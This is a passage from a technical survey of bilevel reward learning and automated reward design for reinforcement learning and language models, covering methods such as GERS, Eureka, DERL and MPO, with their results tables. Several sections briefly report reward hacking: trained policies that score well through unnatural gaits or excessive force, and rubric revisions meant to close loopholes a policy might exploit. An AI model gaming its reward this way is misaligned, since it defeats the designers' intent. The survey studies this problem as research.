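| Method | Main assumptions about the inner problem | Proven rate |
|---|---|---|
| A-PARL | Unique optimum, PL condition, invertible Hessian, exact gradients | 1/ε reward updates |
| SoBiRL | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus | 1/ε reward updates |
| HPGD | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus | 1/ε⁴ samples |
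| Zeng and colleagues, fixed temperature | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus, PL condition, invertible Hessian | 1/ε³ samples |
| Zeng and colleagues, falling temperature | The same, with an entropy bonus that fades to zero | 1/ε¹⁰ samples |
| AHO | Entropy bonus, PL condition, invertible Hessian at the chosen optimum | 1/ε² samples, down to the error floor |

Making ε ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples under AHO's bound, 1,000 times as many under the bound for a fixed temperature, and ten billion times as many under the bound for a falling temperature. The last figure is a proven upper limit, and the algorithm may need far fewer samples in practice. Still, it could explain why most papers keep the entropy bonus and accept a solution to a slightly different problem.

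A 2025 version of SoBiRL that uses sampled gradients has a bound of about 1/ε³·⁵ samples, according to both 2026 papers. All these rates describe how fast a method reaches a stationary point of F, even if F favors behavior that is merely easy to tell apart.

### A learner whose reward is unknown

In the methods above, whoever runs the outer loop knows the reward on which the policy trains. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who does not know it. The leader can change the follower's environment or act in it, but the follower has its own reward, and the leader sees only what the follower does.

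The follower's behavior in a single environment doesn't fully determine its reward, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. This ambiguity does little harm in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it matters here because the leader has to predict how the follower would respond to a different environment. That response depends on how much the follower values each state, and Φ shifts those values. An inferred reward can therefore explain the follower's behavior perfectly and still give the wrong hypergradient.

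This problem can be solved because the leader changes the environment. Each change makes the follower's actions lead to different states, and a wrong Φ that fitted the old behavior generally fails to fit the new behavior. The method, RE-HG, combines the reward estimates from all these environments. Kusaka and colleagues proved that the combined estimate recovers the true reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect the hypergradient. The proof requires sufficiently varied environments, a follower that always responds optimally, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

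One experiment with RE-HG tests directly whether the follower's response matters. In a game with three states, the leader earns a reward when the follower moves to a certain state. The leader can then force the follower back to repeat the move, but the follower receives a penalty each time. A leader that ignored the follower's response learned to do this every time, so the follower learned to avoid the state and the leader stopped earning the reward. The RE-HG leader and a leader that knew the true reward both let the follower go on to the state it preferred. This game involves no preference labels, but PARL's experiments include no such direct test of the policy's response.

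In a larger test, the leader set the insulation and airflow of a building with eight zones, and the follower controlled the heating and cooling. RE-HG did better than the leader that knew the true reward. Kusaka and colleagues explain that the true reward was so steep that the hypergradient became huge and led the informed leader into a poor local optimum. RE-HG discards directions in which the data barely constrain the reward, which kept its estimates moderate. RE-HG still needs a model or simulator of the environment to test its predictions.

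The experiments in this line of work are much smaller than its mathematical ambitions:

| Method | Largest experiment |
|---|---|
| A-PARL | Three simulated robot tasks, five seeds each |
| SoBiRL | One Atari game, five seeds |
| Zeng and colleagues | Fine-tuning a small language model to write cheerful tweets |
| RE-HG | Temperature control in a simulated building, five runs |

The proofs for SoBiRL and for the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues cover policies stored as tables, while their largest experiments used neural networks. Zeng and colleagues also ran a test in the setting their theory covers, where the upper level chooses where to place a goal in a 10 × 10 grid. They could compute the outer signal exactly in this test, and they report that their algorithm reached better solutions than comparable first-order methods.

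## Tuning a reward from validation scores alone

To compute a hypergradient, an algorithm needs records of what the policy did in the environments that supply the outer signal. Sometimes the people who run those environments won't share the records. For example, a security company might train an agent to find weaknesses in computer networks. The company can watch every step in its own practice network, but a client who tests the agent on a private copy of a live network may report only a score. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper by Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, gives a similar example of a use for GERS (generalization via evolutionary reward shaping), which tunes a reward from such scores alone.

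The experiments use simulated robots. A policy trains in a single environment with normal physics. The outer signal is its average return in 25 validation environments, which change two physical quantities, such as the weight of the robot's torso and the friction of the floor. The goal is a policy that also works in environments that neither loop has used. GERS adds a weighted sum to the original reward:

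r_φ(s, a) = r(s, a) + φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ + …

The x's are the robot's state variables and actions, rescaled to comparable ranges. Every weight lies between −5 and 5. This weighted sum can favor turning a joint one way over the other, but it can't penalize fast movement in both directions. The validation score includes only the original reward.

### How CMA-ES searches

GERS looks for good weights with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard way to optimize a list of numbers when the only information about each list is a score. As Hansen (2016) explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, the algorithm draws its candidates from a multivariate normal distribution. The distribution has a center m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which determines how far the candidates spread in each direction. In each generation, the algorithm draws candidates

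x = m + σ · (a random draw with covariance C),

ranks them by score, and moves the center to a weighted average of the best ones, often the top half:

m ← w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + …

Here x₍₁₎ is the best candidate. The weights w add up to 1 and are largest for the best candidates. The algorithm then stretches C in the directions that led to good candidates. It increases σ if the center keeps moving in the same direction and reduces it if successive moves cancel out.

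In the two-action example, suppose the candidates for the reward gap D are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The last two train the best policies, so averaging them with equal weights moves the center from 0.05 to 0.15. Only the order of the scores matters, but noise can change that order. If the experimenter estimates each F from 100 trials, D = −0.1 will score higher than D = 0.1 nearly one time in four.

### One generation of GERS

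Before the search, PPO trains a policy on the original reward for 30 million steps. This policy is both the starting point for GERS and the baseline in the experiments. The search then runs for up to 100 generations:

1. CMA-ES draws 60 candidate rewards.
2. Sixty copies of the current policy train in parallel, each on its own candidate reward, for 81,920 steps.
3. Each copy plays four episodes in each of the 25 validation environments. Its average return, a single number, is its score.
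4. CMA-ES updates its distribution using the ranking of the 60 scores.
5. The copy with the highest score becomes the starting policy for the next generation.

All copies in a generation start from the same set of positions, so none gets an easier test. These positions change each generation. Usaratniwart and colleagues carry forward the best policy of the current generation rather than the best one so far, because a lucky score could otherwise keep a mediocre policy in place.

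Carrying the policy forward saves a lot of training, but each candidate's score then measures only how well its reward improves one particular policy over 81,920 steps. A reward whose benefits take longer to appear will rank low, much as it would with LIRPG's one-step derivative. The final policy has also trained on up to 100 different rewards in succession. The paper reports no test of the last reward on a fresh policy, so the experiments don't show whether that reward is useful by itself.

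### Test results

The final test used 100 new environments, with physical quantities between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values, the same range as in validation. Besides plain PPO, the researchers tested domain randomization, which trains one policy on many varied environments. The policy trained for 50 million steps on the 25 validation environments and the original one, with full access to what happened in them. The figures are average test returns over five runs, with standard deviations.

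| Task | Plain PPO | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS averaged higher than plain PPO on all four tasks and higher than domain randomization on two. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the spreads are too large to rank the methods with confidence.

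The researchers report that no difference was statistically significant after they corrected for making eight comparisons, but five runs per method were too few for any difference to reach significance. On InvertedPendulum and Hopper, all five GERS runs beat all five PPO runs. This gives p = 0.0079, the lowest value their rank test can produce with five runs per method, but the corrected threshold was 0.00625. With six runs per method, the same complete separation would have given p = 0.0022.

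The researchers also tried values up to 4.5 times normal. On most tasks, the GERS policies still did well when one quantity went beyond the range used in validation, but returns fell sharply when both did.

GERS took far more training than domain randomization. A full search uses 100 × 60 × 81,920 steps, or about 490 million, and the initial policy adds another 30 million, while domain randomization uses 50 million. (On InvertedPendulum, the search stopped early.) Validation takes another 600,000 episodes, which is 600 million steps on HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. In the network example, the client would have to run the agent 600,000 times. GERS therefore suits cases where running that many tests is practical but the records have to stay private. If the records are available, domain randomization gives similar results with about a tenth of the training.

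### The best of 60 policies

Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from selecting among policies rather than from the rewards. GERS trains thousands of policies and repeatedly keeps the one with the best validation score. Plain PPO training doesn't include this selection.

If 60 policies are equally good and their validation scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero, the highest score overstates its policy's performance by 2.3 standard deviations of the error on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives figures of 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when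 the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

This kind of luck doesn't inflate the GERS results in the table, because they come from separate test environments. But selection can also produce real improvement. PPO involves chance, so two policies trained on the same reward can differ in how well they cope with new physics. If their true quality has standard deviation s and the scoring error has standard deviation e, the formulas of Hu and Tang give the winner's average lead over the group:

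measured lead = κ √(s² + e²)

real lead = κ s² / √(s² + e²)

For 60 candidates, κ is about 2.3. If s and e are equal, the winner appears 3.3s better than average but is actually about 1.6s better. GERS then makes 60 copies of the winner and repeats the process. Over 100 generations, this selection could produce policies that generalize well even if the reward never changed, because PPO's randomness would vary the copies as mutation does.

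As future work, the paper proposes a control run that would settle whether changing the reward helps. It would use GERS with the original reward throughout, training sixty copies with different random seeds and keeping the scoring, selection and number of generations the same. If these policies did as well on the test environments as those from GERS with changed rewards, changing the reward would have contributed nothing. Any clear advantage over the control would have to come from the changed rewards.

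Even then, the search might not have learned which rewards are good. Training on varied rewards produces more varied policies, which increases s and lets selection improve the result more. A further run could check for this by drawing the weights from a fixed distribution. This is worth testing because CMA-ES did not converge, and its candidates were still widely spread at the end. The researchers attribute this to the short training runs, which leave policies half-trained and make the rankings unreliable. Longer runs would risk overfitting to the training environment. The starting policy also changes every generation, so the best reward may keep changing too.

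### Rewards written as programs

CMA-ES can only adjust the numbers in a formula someone has already chosen. An older line of work also searches for the formula itself. Niekum (2010, *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*) treated the reward as a small computer program and evolved it with PushGP, a genetic programming system. Niekum tested it in the 2009 environment where a thirsty agent cannot eat.

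Evolution found a better reward than the earlier exhaustive search when its programs could use only the agent's hunger and thirst, because it wasn't restricted to preset values. It found a slightly better one still when the programs could also use the agent's position. Adding up to four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little. These were early results in one small grid, but they suggested that searching over programs could scale better than trying every reward.

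*Eureka* replaced random mutation with a language model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the source code of its simulator, without the reward. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in Python, PPO trained a policy on each, and a task metric, such as the success rate, scored the policies. The next round's prompt included the best reward and a summary of how the value of each of its components changed during training. The researchers ran this search five times per task, producing 400 candidate rewards.

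The resulting rewards trained better policies than expert-written ones on 83% of the 29 tasks. Removing the summary lowered the average score on one set of tasks by 28.6%, because a score alone doesn't show what to fix. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than one round of 32, so the gains did not come only from trying more rewards.

*Eureka* also handles the selection problem better than GERS does. After the search, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on the winning reward and reported their average score. A lucky training run during the search can't raise this average, so a high score is evidence about the reward itself. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same two-stage approach for choosing hyperparameters, ideally with many more runs in the second stage. However, Ma and colleagues used the best of ten checkpoints from each new run, and *Deep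 Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns that taking a maximum in this way biases scores upward. Ma and colleagues did this for every method, which limits the bias in the comparison.

### Successors to Eureka

Later methods mostly change how the language model uses earlier attempts. *Eureka* builds on the best reward of the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. REvolve keeps a population of rewards, and *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all previous rewards in a search tree. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles: proposing new ideas, making cautious repairs and combining good rewards.

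Chang and colleagues compared these methods on six robot tasks, using the same language model for all of them. They normalized the scores so that training on a sparse reward gives 0 and training on the human-written reward gives 1. The average scores were 1.46 for Eureka, 1.85 for REvolve, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 2.49 for R2E. Much of R2E's lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the human-written reward scored only 0.12 and R2E scored a perfect 1.00, or 8.1 on the normalized scale. Without this task, R2E's average is 1.36 and Eureka's is 1.13.

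More candidates also helped. On a two-handed task with a pen, R2E's success rate was 39% after one round of 16 candidates, 90% after five rounds and 92% after seven. Each candidate requires a full training run, which can take hours. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) tried to make better use of each run by letting a language-model agent look through the complete record of past attempts and decide what to try next. Given the same number of candidates as five other methods, the agent achieved a success rate 29.9% higher than their average on ten hand-manipulation tasks.

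An independent comparison, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), found smaller differences between the published methods. It reimplemented six of them in one framework, gave all but one nearly the same training budget, and ran each on some or all of 21 tasks. REvolve did best overall, but no other method consistently beat the rest. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, and these did not include starting each new policy from the best one so far, as GERS does.

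The researchers then tried 24 combinations of design choices on four tasks. The one they chose, ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than the method it was based on. That figure may be partly luck, because they chose ERA-U for its results on these same tasks. So they ranked the methods again without any of the seven tasks used during development, and ERA-U and a close variant still took the top two places.

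Held-out tasks and fresh training runs can show that a high score was luck, but they can't correct a metric that rewards the wrong behavior. Two of the researchers rated videos of the trained policies. On two tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 policies reached at least 75% of the score that counts as success, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A hand-written policy that hopped backward scored about as well. In another simulation, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

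## Tuning rewards for language models by the model they produce

*Eureka* and its successors trained a robot policy on every candidate reward and compared the results. Developers of language models usually take the two-stage route, because training a language model takes far more computation than training a robot policy. They judge the reward model, a neural network that scores answers to prompts, by its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the better answer in a labeled pair higher. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show that this accuracy only weakly predicts how good the resulting language model will be.

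### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy gradients also depend on the gaps between them. Suppose a prompt has a good, a mediocre and a terrible answer, and the language model gives each of the first two about half the time and almost never gives the terrible one. One reward model scores the answers 1, 0.98 and −1, and another scores them 1, −0.9 and −1. Both are perfectly accurate and use the same range. As in the two-action example, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the gap between the scores of the two common answers, with p = 0.5 here. The gradient is 0.005 with the narrow gap and 0.475 with the wide one, so the language model improves 95 times faster at the start with the wide gap.

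Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance. It is the variance of the scores over the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt, or half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

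(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one.

Training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues also constructed a reward model that gets nearly every comparison wrong but scores one good answer much higher than all the others, so the policy quickly learns to give that answer. If a developer instead samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, without further training, the sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

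In their main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and relabeled the answer pairs in UltraFeedback, a public data set, with its scores. They then fitted five reward models to different mixtures of these pairs and pairs of the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing the scores' order.

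| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

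Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one learned reward even worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward leveled off sooner and could start to fall.

Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But the five fitted models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so only the artificial sixth model distinguishes the two explanations. The evidence against accuracy on answers from other sources, which a fixed benchmark measures, is stronger.

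Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model was not the same for every language model. One reward model produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest gains in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

Benchmark studies have found similar limits. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with the results of training on them with PPO. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results were significantly worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used for the policy. In *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy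 Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), Li, Zeng and colleagues had already attributed a mismatch between reward model and policy to training them in separate stages.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether benchmarks for individual users' preferences rank reward models in the same order as PPO training does. Two existing benchmarks had rank correlations of 0.03 and 0.14 with the PPO order, and the new one had 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. The comparison included only six reward models, and a random order of six would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The new benchmark may therefore be no better than chance at predicting the order.

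### A language model that learns to write rewards

The direct remedy is to train a policy on each reward and score the policy. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with a method called DERL. DERL also trains the model that writes the rewards, called the proposer, on the results of its own proposals, whereas *Eureka* used GPT-4 to write rewards without updating its weights.

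The proposer is a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. It combines a few ready-made measurements, called primitives, into a formula. For tasks in which an agent acts over many steps, there are four:

- g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.
- g₂, g₃ and g₄ are the average scores of the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. A simple rule scores each step by checking whether the action matches the purpose the agent gave for it.

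One formula the proposer wrote was g₁ + g₂ · (g₃/2) − g₄/3. An attempt that succeeds (g₁ = 1) with averages of g₂ = 0.5, g₃ = 1 and g₄ = 0 earns 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25.

In each outer step, the proposer writes eight formulas, and each one trains a separate copy of the policy on 80% of the training tasks. The outer signal v is the copy's success rate on the other 20%. The proposer's weights ψ then move in the direction

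average of v · ∇ψ log P_ψ(formula),

so formulas that trained better policies become more likely. A formula that doesn't run counts as a score of 0. This is an ordinary policy gradient with the whole inner training run as the environment, much like the method of Pappalardo and colleagues for robot arms.

Both levels use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several attempts at the same task, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying a reward formula by a positive constant or adding a constant to it therefore has no effect, and a term with a tiny weight can have a large effect. For example, if the reward is g₁ + 0.01 · g₂, where g₁ is the success term, and every attempt in a group succeeds, then g₁ cancels and the differences in g₂ have the same effect as if their weight were 1.

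Cheng and colleagues tested two versions. DERL-base searches for a single formula and then trains a fresh policy on it. DERL-full divides training into rounds, picks a formula for each round, and continues from the best policy so far. For its final test, it also trains a fresh policy, using the chosen formulas in the same order. The table shows average success rates over four runs for policies with 1.5 billion parameters. ALFWorld simulates a household in text, and ScienceWorld is a set of simple science tasks. RLVMR is an earlier method that uses a hand-designed reward for individual steps, and its results come from its own paper.

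| Training reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four primitives | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL-base | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL-full | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

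DERL-base's lead over the plain average is within the uncertainty of four runs on familiar tasks, but much clearer on new kinds of task. DERL-full reaches 98.2% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, the largest gain in the table, but is barely ahead of DERL-base on new kinds of ScienceWorld task. On ALFWorld, DERL-full instead leads DERL-base by 11 points on new kinds of task and by less than one point on familiar tasks.

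The gains were smaller in mathematics, where rewarding correct final answers already works well. The experiments trained a policy with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH. Replacing the reward for correct answers with an average that also rewarded neat formatting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.6% to 86.5% but lowered it on MATH from 58.8% to 55.8%. With the formula from DERL-base, the policy reached 87.0% on GSM8K and 60.2% on MATH.

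An additional experiment on GSM8K tests whether an outer loop learns anything or just benefits from many attempts, a question GERS left open. Three proposers each wrote eight reward formulas per round for seven rounds, and these were used to train policies with 1.5 billion parameters. The final policies solved 79.2% of the test problems with DERL-base, 77.2% with GPT-4o, which saw earlier scores but did not train on them, and 76.5% with the best formula from an untrained copy of DERL's proposer. Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8%. Across the rounds, the average policy score rose from 75.1% to 78.3% with DERL but did not improve with the other two proposers.

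The proposer may be learning something fairly basic. In one ALFWorld run, the average validation score rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.87 in the fourth, mainly because the proposer stopped writing formulas that failed to run or penalized success. The best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. The same formula, tried three times in the fourth round, scored between 0.875 and 0.893, so the validation scores could not reliably rank the working formulas.

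The proposer can also correct a misleading primitive. When the researchers reversed the sign of the formatting measurement, so that it penalized correct formatting, the proposer gave it a negative weight. The final policy reached 77.8%, above the 75.8% from rewarding correct answers alone. BiPaRS had similarly learned to reverse harmful hints.

### Preferences on the model's own text

DERL's outer signal requires tasks whose answers a program can check. For other tasks, the outer signal can come from preferences about what the trained model writes, as in PARL. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the task of writing cheerful tweets, using the penalty method described earlier, which compares two policies instead of computing second derivatives.

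A rule-based program scored the sentiment of each text from −1 to 1 and labeled the higher-scoring text in each pair as preferred. The outer signal was how well the reward model predicted these labels on pairs written by the current language model. Both models were small transformers with four layers.

This experiment compares the penalty method with two others. Standard two-stage training uses only labels on texts from the original language model. An alternating method updates the reward model and the language model in turn, using a newly labeled pair of texts each time, but ignores how changing the reward will change the next texts. The penalty method ended with substantially more cheerful tweets than standard training and also did better than the alternating method. Fresh labels alone therefore don't explain the gain over standard training. The PARL experiments had not ruled out that explanation.

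A third comparison method estimated how the policy responds to changes in the reward by training on slightly different rewards and comparing the results, as in the black-box search of the two-action example. It took many inner training steps and gave inaccurate estimates.

Zeng and colleagues left out the entropy bonus in this experiment, so their convergence proof does not cover it. The sentiment program provided the labels and the final measurement, so the result shows that the method was better at raising this program's scores. Human readers might not agree that the tweets were better.

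### The likelihood of good examples

Developers sometimes have examples of good output but neither preferences nor a program to check answers. For such cases, Benechehab and colleagues use the probability that the trained model assigns to these examples as the outer signal. They have tested the idea only on small prediction models and leave fine-tuning language models to future work.

Their reward compares the model's output ŷ with the real example y. For a single number, it is

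r_u(ŷ, y) = −u(ŷ − y)²,

and the outer loop chooses u. Suppose the examples vary around their mean with variance σ², and the model draws its outputs from a normal distribution with variance b². With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the inner loop maximizes

−u · (b² + σ² + the squared error of the model's mean) + (λ/2) log b² + a constant.

For any u, the best mean is the true mean and the best variance is b² = λ/(2u). The examples are most probable when b² = σ², so the outer loop should choose u = λ/(2σ²), which makes the penalty weaker when the data are noisier. If λ is 0.1 and σ² is 1, u should be 0.05. A plain squared distance, with u = 1, would give the model a variance of only 0.05, so its predictions would be far too narrow.

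The researchers used implicit differentiation to learn the reward for models that predict how the simulated HalfCheetah robot will move. On three data sets, the learned reward reduced the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) from 4.2–8.0 with the plain squared distance to 2.1–2.3. The squared errors hardly changed, as expected if u mainly controls the spread of the predictions.

However, training directly on the likelihood gave a negative log-likelihood of only 0.5 to 0.7. When the outer signal is a smooth function of the model on fixed data, a developer can optimize it without any reward, so learning a reward has to offer some other benefit. Here the benefit was accuracy, since direct training had about twice the squared error or more. For language models, Benechehab and colleagues hope the benefit will be that the model forgets less of what it already knew, as recent studies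 suggest happens with reinforcement learning.

In two classification tests, they skipped the outer loop and estimated the reward from the variance of the training data. Accuracy was 82.0% on one data set and 52.4% on the other, compared with 75.5% and 38.2% for the plain squared distance and 79.8% and 48.6% for direct training. These results support the formula for the best reward but don't test the bilevel algorithm.

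### Weighting preference labels by a held-out loss

A held-out loss can also decide how much to trust each preference label. Give label i a weight vᵢ, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be its loss in a model with parameters θ. The inner loop fits the model to the weighted labels, and the outer signal is the loss L on a separate set of labels that the developer trusts. After one inner step of size α,

θ′ = θ − α Σ vᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ),

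and the derivative of L(θ′) with respect to vᵢ is

−α ∇L(θ′) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

A label gains weight if learning from it also lowers the held-out loss, and loses weight if it raises that loss.

In the two-action example, suppose careless judges have produced equal numbers of labels for A and for B, while the trusted labels favor A 73% of the time. Ordinary fitting leaves the reward gap at 0. The outer loop raises the weights of the labels for A and lowers those for B until the A labels together count 2.7 times as much, which brings the gap to its true value of 1. Because it treats all labels for B alike, it does not separate the mistakes from the genuine preferences. On real data, where prompts and answers differ, the outer loop can weight labels more selectively, but it may overfit if the trusted set is small.

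Whether the held-out loss measures the trained policy depends on what the inner loop fits. If it fits a reward model, the loss is another measure of label prediction, with the weaknesses that Razin and colleagues found. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead fits the language model to the preference pairs, using an implicit reward proportional to log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), where π₀ is the model before training. The held-out loss then measures the trained policy, but only by the probabilities the policy gives to existing answers, so a policy could rank these answers correctly and still write poor ones.

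*Open Rubric System* (2026) searches for a better rubric, a written list of grading criteria that a language model uses to score answers. A second language model proposes edits, and the search keeps the versions that agree most often with about 2,000 held-out human preference labels. The second model is given only the overall accuracy, not the labels, which reduces the risk of fitting the rubric to individual examples. But the search doesn't train a policy on each rubric, so it can't select rubrics by how well the resulting policies perform.

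### What repeated training forces the methods to approximate

In its ALFWorld search, DERL-base trained 128 policies for 40 epochs each, a total of 5,120 epochs, while the final policy needed only 100. DERL-full used 800 epochs for its search because all candidates in a round continued from the same policy. On GSM8K, four formulas per round worked as well as eight, which halves the computation. Even so, every method replaces part of the ideal calculation with something that takes less computation.

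| Method | Ideal calculation | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| DERL-base | A fully trained policy for each formula | A shorter run on 80% of the training tasks |
| DERL-full | A full run for each possible sequence of formulas | One short round at a time, keeping the best policy |
| Zeng and colleagues | Two fully trained policies before each change to the reward | Small updates to both policies along with the reward |
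| Benechehab and colleagues | An exact inner optimum and an exact solution for its response | Limited inner training and an approximate linear solver |
| Weighted preference labels | A model refitted to convergence for each set of weights | The effect of one training step |

Short runs favor rewards that help quickly, as they did in LIRPG and GERS. Cheng and colleagues suggest another way to reduce computation, which they have not tested. They would search for the reward with a small policy, then use it to train a large one. The reward may not transfer well, because Razin and colleagues found that the reward model that worked best for training one language model was often not the best for another.

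### Revising the reward without testing the result

The approach that takes the least compute is to change the reward during a single training run without measuring whether the change helped. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, Meta Policy Optimization (MPO). One language model grades the policy's answers with a rubric, and another, the meta reward model, rewrites the rubric during training. The rewrites are meant to close loopholes that the policy might exploit and to make the grading finer as the answers improve.

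In the main test, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned to write argumentative essays. After every ten batches, the meta reward model received a sample of recent prompts, essays and scores, along with the current rubric. It looked for grading errors, wrote a refined rubric for each essay in the sample, and merged these rubrics into one. This happened 40 times in a single pass through about 26,000 prompts. The grader and the meta reward model each had 32 or 72 billion parameters.

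MPO has no outer signal in the sense of the bilevel problem. It responds to the policy, since the meta reward model examines what the policy has written, but it never compares a policy trained on the new rubric with one trained on the old. A revision that made the essays worse would stay in force unless the meta reward model detected the problem in a later sample. The rewards during training can't reveal the problem either, since they rose partly because the revisions added criteria and widened the scoring ranges.

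Kim and colleagues used an outside judge only after training, when GPT-4o compared the finished models' essays in 10,000 pairings. The MPO models beat those trained on the initial rubric, on a rubric written by experts, and on one that an automatic prompt-writing tool had refined beforehand. A larger grader helped most, followed by a larger meta reward model. So rewriting the rubric can help even without an outer signal. To turn MPO into a bilevel method, the researchers could train copies of the policy on the old and new rubrics and let the outside judge choose between them. This would require additional training for each of the 40 revisions.

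*MetaRubric* (2026) trains the policy on a fixed rubric for one stage, then uses a fixed rule to give more weight to the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often. The rule assumes that more weight on a failed criterion will help the policy meet it. A bilevel method would check that assumption by training on the new weights, and would lower the weight of a criterion if pursuing it made the answers worse overall.

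*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a training loop with no human labels, outside reward model or stronger teacher. One model writes a rubric for each question, and a small judge (as few as 0.6 billion parameters) uses it to compare two answers. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if the judge ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The pairs come entirely from the policy's own output. If the method for choosing the better answer in each pair is consistently biased, the rubric writer is rewarded for reproducing that bias, and the policy then trains on the resulting rubric.

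## What the outer signal must be, and whether it is a proxy again

Bilevel methods depend on their outer signals just as the rubric writer depends on the choices it learns from. The table compares the eight main cases, and its last column is a rough judgement.

| Case | Outer signal | Who supplies it | How often the outer loop uses it | Separate from the inner loop's data? | Distance from the designer's goal |
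|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes search, 2010 | Meals in a lifetime | Simulator | Once per simulated lifetime | No, same lifetime | None |
| LIRPG | Extrinsic return | Game or simulator | After every policy update | No, same episode | Small: Atari scores are clipped |
| Lifetime rewards, 2020 | Extrinsic return over a lifetime, partly predicted | Simulator | Every five policy updates | Same lifetime, but the policy trains only on the learned reward | Small: distant rewards count less |
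| BiPaRS and BARFI | Return in the true reward | Simulator | After one policy update or 15 | Mostly not | None, if the true reward is right |
| Meta-Reward-Net | How well the Q-function predicts labels | Scripted teacher | Every 1,000 to 10,000 steps | No, same labels | Large: it doesn't measure the policy's behavior |
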